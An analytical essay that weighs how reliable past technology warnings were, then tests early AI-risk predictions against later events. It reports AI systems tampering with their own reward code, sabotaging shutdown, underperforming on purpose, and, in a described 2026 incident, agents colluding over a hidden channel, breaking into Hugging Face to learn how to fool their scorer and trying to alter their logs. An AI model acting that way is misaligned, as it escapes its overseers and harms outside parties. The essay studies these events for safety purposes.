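The list shows that critics of regulation have often been careless. For instance, they had called the destruction of the ozone layer a false alarm, though it was real. But "four out of 88" isn't the rate of false alarms. More than a third of the cases on the list are undecided. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner called real or false, 4 were false, or about 13%. If half of the undecided risks also turned out not to exist, the figure would be 20 of 64, or 31%.

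Their definition also leaves out false alarms that regulators rightly ignored. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many parents into refusing the vaccine, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of overregulation, but it removes some of the clearest examples for anyone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong.

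Cox (2007) went further in *Regulatory False Positives*, objecting to the original version of the review, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published in a journal. He said they had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. By such standards, reviewers could call even a nonexistent risk real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

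Recombinant DNA research is missing from the list of 88, although it looks like a strong candidate. Official rules restricted it, and the feared danger turned out not to exist. Its absence suggests that the search missed some false alarms, perhaps because it relied on books by critics who were mainly interested in chemicals and food.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows what a false alarm can cost. Twelve soldiers in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Fearing another pandemic, President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Swine flu did not come back that winter. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme,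 states and cities spent $24 million, and lawsuits cost about another $100 million.

Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong given what people knew. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. Ignoring inflation, if vaccination could have prevented all the costs of a similar pandemic, a programme costing about $224 million would have been worth it if the chance of one was above roughly 6%. If vaccination could have prevented only a fifth of the costs, the chance would have had to be nearly 30%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials thought they couldn't distribute it fast enough if they waited, but since no pandemic came, storing it would have avoided most of the harm.

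### Can we trust the cases people remember?

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used a better method of choosing cases. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 public controversies about health and technology, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list that another researcher had published in 1977, and checked how they had turned out. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

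Another man chose Mazur's cases, and he could not know how all of them would end, so the 58% success rate is more believable than any we could calculate from the Environment Agency's volumes. But there were only 31 cases. If they were a random sample of such controversies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The warnings had also all reached the newspapers, and most were about products already in use, so the rate for warnings about technologies decades away could be much lower.

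He also looked for signs that distinguish good warnings from bad ones. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government agency or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage made no difference. These signs would have helped people judge the warning from Molina and Rowland, university chemists who published in a scientific journal, but not the one from Berg and his colleagues, who were just as respectable and were wrong. They would also have counted against Rachel Carson's warnings about DDT, because she wrote as a journalist and a citizen.

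Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who makes his living largely by picking companies to invest in, is less hopeful. In a review of a book about experts whose warnings of disaster went unheeded, he says he ignores most such warnings because he sees too little difference between the right ones and the mistaken ones. The book described people who turned out to be right. To learn to recognise them beforehand, readers would also need to study people who sounded the same but were wrong.

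Warnings can seem more reliable than they were because historians are more likely to remember the correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give 1,000 warnings about new technologies and only 20 are correct. Historians remember half of the correct ones, because a disaster followed, but only one in a hundred of the others. They will remember ten correct warnings and about ten mistaken ones. Someone who studies only the remembered cases will think that about half of all warnings are correct, when only 2% were.

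A warning may also look like a false alarm in hindsight because it led people to prevent the disaster. Many people still argue about whether the year 2000 problem was a false alarm, because programmers did so much work before the date. Warnings about the ozone layer are not remembered this way, mainly because the hole appeared before governments had finished acting.

Stories about early warnings also become more impressive as people retell them. Wellerstein says that Szilard's patent looks visionary only if you ignore the wrong and confused parts, and that historians find it more fun to write about Szilard and Einstein than about committees. Grace investigated Szilard and Asilomar because people had cited both as successes in dealing with a danger in advance, and she found that the benefits of both were smaller or less certain than the usual story suggests. If people chose these examples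 because they seemed the best available, the typical early warning has probably achieved even less.

There are few other cases to check. Grace asked Wellerstein for more examples of people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He mentioned nuclear-tipped rockets, which many people foresaw at the end of the Second World War, but said little came of that foresight except investment in the rockets.

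## What came of early thought about AI risk?

Most old warnings about technology are hard to judge because historians collect them already knowing the outcome. AI is a partial exception, because both those who wanted early work on its dangers and those who wanted to wait published their predictions years before anyone could check them. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, but by late 2026 enough had happened to test several of their shorter-term predictions.

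### What people wrote before 2016

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people give a task to a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to play better than he could, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces only what people put into it. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

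Neither Wiener nor Good left a research programme, but Yudkowsky began one in the 2000s. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to academics and technology executives. Bostrom added that a machine might behave well while weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe.

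### Ideas that experiments later took up

Researchers have since looked for several of these behaviours in real AI systems, including reward tampering, which Alexander had suggested studying in 2015. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a series of tasks that were easy to cheat at, then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about one in 700), although nobody had trained it to do so. It did this only after training that had rewarded easier kinds of cheating.

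Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems, looked for the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro had predicted. In 2025, it gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and told it to allow a shutdown partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the problems. So the model may have misunderstood what people wanted rather than tried to preserve itself. But Omohundro had argued that a machine would resist shutdown in order to finish its task, which doesn't require a fear of death.

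In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran an experiment closer to Bostrom's worry. They let models read a document that said a model with high arithmetic scores would lose some of its abilities. Several models then gave wrong answers on purpose.

These experiments show that real systems can do things early writers described, but not how often they do them, because the researchers designed situations to elicit the behaviour. Engineers would also have discovered some of this behaviour without reading Bostrom. In 2016, an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets, because that earned more points than finishing the race. For reward tampering, early thought may have given people only a few years' extra warning.

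### Machines that nobody built

Other early work assumed a kind of machine that was never built. Yudkowsky expected programmers to hand-write a "seed AI" that would then improve itself by rewriting its own code. In 2013, he and a colleague at MIRI studied how such a program could trust its successor. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own proofs reliable. A program that accepts only successors it can prove safe therefore has trouble approving one that reasons as powerfully as it does.

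Companies instead trained large neural networks on text, and these networks don't choose their successors by proving theorems. The mathematics may be correct and might become useful one day, but it has had little bearing on the systems people built. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it has since turned mainly to persuading governments and the public. Hanson had predicted this kind of waste when he said that useful anticipation needs a concrete design.

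In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett criticised a more central idea. He argued that early writers had expected people to struggle to specify human values to a machine, yet GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral questions about as well as most people. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them. Bostrom's book supports their answer, since he had written that a machine built to make people happy might know they didn't want electrodes in their brains and still put them there. Barnett was right, however, that a model which understands human values is useful, because people can ask it to check other models' actions, which early writers seldom planned for.

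### Dangers they overlooked

Early writers often pictured one powerful machine in a laboratory and asked how to keep it there. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of such a machine in two typed conversations and persuaded both opponents to let him out. But companies connected their systems to the internet and offered them to millions of people long before the systems were very powerful. Few early writers considered what these weaker systems might do to their users. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered people excessively, even when they described harmful plans.

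Early writers also wrote much more about how to control AI than about who would own it or how powerful people might misuse it, though Bostrom had discussed how one group might use superintelligence to dominate the world. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, the AI researcher worried that companies could use AI to create monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents. He thought the media and the public still paid too little attention to such misuse in 2026.

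### How have Hanson's expectations held up?

Hanson's predictions from 2019 and 2022 deserve the same test.

| What Hanson expected | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is at least a century away | Undecided, but many senior researchers think automated AI research may be close |
| Progress will be smooth | Fairly smooth, but much faster than he thought |
| AI systems will be about as specialised as human workers | A few general models do many kinds of work |
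| Small failures will come before large ones | Several small failures and no catastrophe |
| Firms will quickly notice a misbehaving system | OpenAI took about a week to discover its agents' most serious attack |

Hanson based his long timeline partly on the opinions of experienced researchers. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was close to human-level AI. In July 2026, staff of the leading Western laboratories published a statement that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Automating AI research isn't the same as reaching human-level ability in everything, and the signatories' companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress.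 But by Hanson's own standard, the evidence against his timeline is now much stronger.

Some sceptics point out that similar predictions have been made for years. Jeffrey Ding, who studies AI policy, remarks in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that people around him have said since 2017 that artificial general intelligence is two years away. Hanson made a similar comparison with space colonisation, whose enthusiasts had said for fifty years that its time had come. These repeated predictions are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but not a reason to believe that artificial general intelligence is a century away.

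Hanson was closer to right about how smoothly AI would progress. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later measurements showed faster growth. The improvement has been steady rather than sudden, but doubling every seven months would multiply the length by about 4,000 in seven years.

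So smooth progress can still reach its goal early. Hanson asked how far researchers had come in twenty years and assumed that rate would continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had covered 10% of the distance. At the same speed, the rest would take 180 years. If their speed instead rose steadily from then on, doubling every five years, the rest would take about 23 years.

Hanson was least accurate about specialisation. He thought most of the value in intelligence, as in industry, came from many narrow tools, so different firms would sell systems for different tasks. By 2026, a single general model could read scientific papers, write programs and train other models. In 2022, Hanson wrote that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". No system has mounted one since, but OpenAI's agents came closer in 2026 than he probably expected.

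### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an AI system to find and exploit flaws in software. It ran many copies of the models as agents and meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how some 1,200 agents turned a file-sharing system into a secret message board. They sent about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

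The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks properly. Because the automatic scorer might detect this, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed the release of its next model. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic had temporarily stopped some training (Kahn, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, a configuration error gave another OpenAI model limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

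### Which side can claim these events?

People who favoured early work can point out that the agents cheated to get a reward, gathered access they had no permission to use and hid what they had done. This is better evidence than the laboratory experiments because nobody had set up the test to provoke it. OpenAI's investigators also found a cause that early writers would recognise. In an earlier training run, an agent had broken into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

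In February 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, listed signs that people might be losing control of AI. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* later matched the summer's incidents to these signs, classifying Claude's break-ins at Anthropic, for instance, as unauthorised acquisition of resources. However, the same people wrote the list and judged the match, and they wrote the list only five months before the attack. Their success therefore supports watching for signs of trouble more than it supports thinking decades ahead.

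Hanson could cite the same events as support for his view. He expected AI systems to fail on a small scale first, and they did. Nobody died, the companies paused, and investigators gained transcripts that nobody could have studied in 2015. Others also saw an ordinary failure. Dan Shipper, quoted in Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), dismissed the story of scheming machines because OpenAI had trained an unusually persistent model and tested it without its usual safeguards against hacking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the events a "normal accident," a sociologist's term for a failure that complicated, closely linked systems will eventually produce.

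The details support Hanson less. In 2022, he imagined a taxi firm whose AI stopped sending cars to passengers, and said the firm would quickly notice and replace it. Agents that cheat in secret are harder to catch, because they appear to succeed and no stranded passenger complains. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, and took another three days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

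So the signs were visible, but people did not act on them until somebody outside the company suffered, much like the students in the smoky room that Yudkowsky describes. But his scenario of a machine that overwhelms everyone without warning also fits badly, since the agents left plenty of evidence and people stopped them.

Hanson was also calm because he expected AI systems from different suppliers to compete, which would limit the harm any one of them could do. He thought it implausible that they would all naturally cooperate. The agents at OpenAI cooperated readily, but they were copies of two models from one company, with the same kind of task. Their behaviour suggests that nobody should rely on copies to check one another, but it is weak evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave.

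An event that both sides expected is only weak evidence for either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small, visible failure before any large one was 90% likely on Hanson's view and 50% likely on Yudkowsky's. The failure would favour Hanson's view by 1.8 to 1. If it was 20% likely on Hanson's view that the company would overlook the attack for a week, and 60% likely on Yudkowsky's, that delay would favour Yudkowsky's view by 3 to 1. Together, the two facts would favour Yudkowsky's view by about 1.7 to 1, but slightly different guesses could reverse the result.

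### Investigators and broken promises

The clearest benefit of early concern about AI is that people were ready to investigate. METR began in 2022 as part of another non-profit, and the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. In August 2026, the institute published its own report on the unsanctioned behaviour of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in cyber tests. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, onto its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on what the agents had said to one another and why they had joined the attack.

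They had six days there and studied only one week of activity. For a thorough investigation, METR wants to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But even limited access has been useful. In October, METR and Redwood reported finding a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not checked this.

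These organisations were founded only three or four years before the attack, which fits Hanson's rule that people should build a field shortly before they need it. However, many of the founders of METR and Redwood came to the subject through the older movement around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Without that movement, OpenAI might have had to look for investigators among people who understood hacking but not how AI models behave.

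Promises have not lasted as well as organisations. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later, it did pause some training because its own systems had caused trouble. People who make a promise about a distant danger can't foresee how hard it will be to keep. The summer pauses show that an incident can achieve more than a promise, at least for a few weeks.

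In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry control its pace. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page calls his proposal unrealistic and mostly a bid for political control of AI. Anthropic will find that suspicion harder to answer because it has already withdrawn one pledge.

### Did the warnings help to create the danger?

Some critics accuse people who warned about AI of helping to found the companies now building it. In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer. Elon Musk, who had publicly recommended Bostrom's book, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted a company more concerned with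 safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and it suited him to suggest that even his critics had helped him. Large companies would probably have built powerful AI anyway. Google and Facebook were already hiring neural network experts after a striking success in image recognition in 2012 that had nothing to do with fears about superintelligence. But the timing matters too. Suppose the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by two years, at a stage when 2,000 people would have been working on safety each year. That would have eliminated 4,000 person-years of safety work, four times what fifty early researchers could have done in two decades.

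These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The warnings also brought people who cared about safety into the companies, which may have made the companies more careful than others would have been. The accusation is still a better objection than the complaint that early thought was useless, because it means quiet research and public excitement about superintelligence could have had opposite effects.

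### Could machines have done the work later?

Hanson expected that people who waited would get more for their money. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provided some of the best evidence for this so far. In the study, teams of five AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and cheating for rewards. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, tested it for about half an hour on one chip, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and one test for each behaviour stayed hidden until the end.

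The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour and also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the people earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their results.

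Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But if machines can soon do an hour of such work for less than a thirtieth of the price, somebody who spent money on it in 2015 should probably have saved the money.

That conclusion applies only to problems people already know how to measure, and earlier researchers had created the measures. The agents also relied on what people had written, and nearly all of their methods for reducing flattery built on an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the review of earlier research from one run, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement on flattery, compared with 29% with the review. The researchers tried each version only once, so the difference could be luck.

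The results may also be hard to trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor machines notice, even if no machine is trying to deceive anyone. People would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't. This is less likely when a fixed test decides whether a method works, but many important problems have no such test. Chen and colleagues found that their agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. The researchers can't know how many other cases they missed.

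Their study therefore supports leaving routine repairs until later, but it gives much less support to postponing the discovery of new kinds of failure or the invention of ways to measure them. AI can also help only once it is already capable, so anyone who counts on that help must have time to use it before the danger becomes serious.

### What should people prepare for now?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, philosophers at Forethought, accept that some work can wait until machines can do it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine all the inventions of the last hundred years arriving within ten years, while people think and govern no faster than before. Governments would have had a few months to respond to changes that actually took years.

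They want people to start early on problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, or that early choices could settle for good. These include the risk that a small group might use AI to seize power, the question of who may claim resources in space, and the question of how people should treat digital minds if those minds can suffer. Their case depends on the speed of progress. If a country takes five years to pass a law, it normally has five years of change to catch up with, but if progress were ten times faster, it would have fifty years' worth.

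The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the speed and the probabilities behind such plans. In 2024, they argued that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have records of past impacts and a theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters have neither for AI, so they rely on personal judgement. The large gap between specialists' and sceptics' estimates supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on AI risk, even if they refuse to use these estimates.

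In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society over decades, because firms and public bodies adopt new tools slowly. They recommended building resilience, meaning people's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents and help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. They opposed restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few sets of safeguards.

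The attack on Hugging Face counts partly against their view. They had expected ordinary measures, such as isolating systems and monitoring them, to prevent most trouble, but these failed at one of the best-funded companies in the world. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents. But the attack supports the case for resilience, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew about it.

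The two pairs disagree more about the century ahead than about what to do this year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear concentrated power, and they would have little reason to oppose accident reports or protection for whistleblowers. A government could adopt those measures without deciding who is right about the speed of progress. Rules for dividing up space resources, however, are worth the trouble now only if people may have no time to write them later. Resilience can't replace such rules if the first serious mistake is permanent, because it depends on people surviving a failure with enough power left to correct it.
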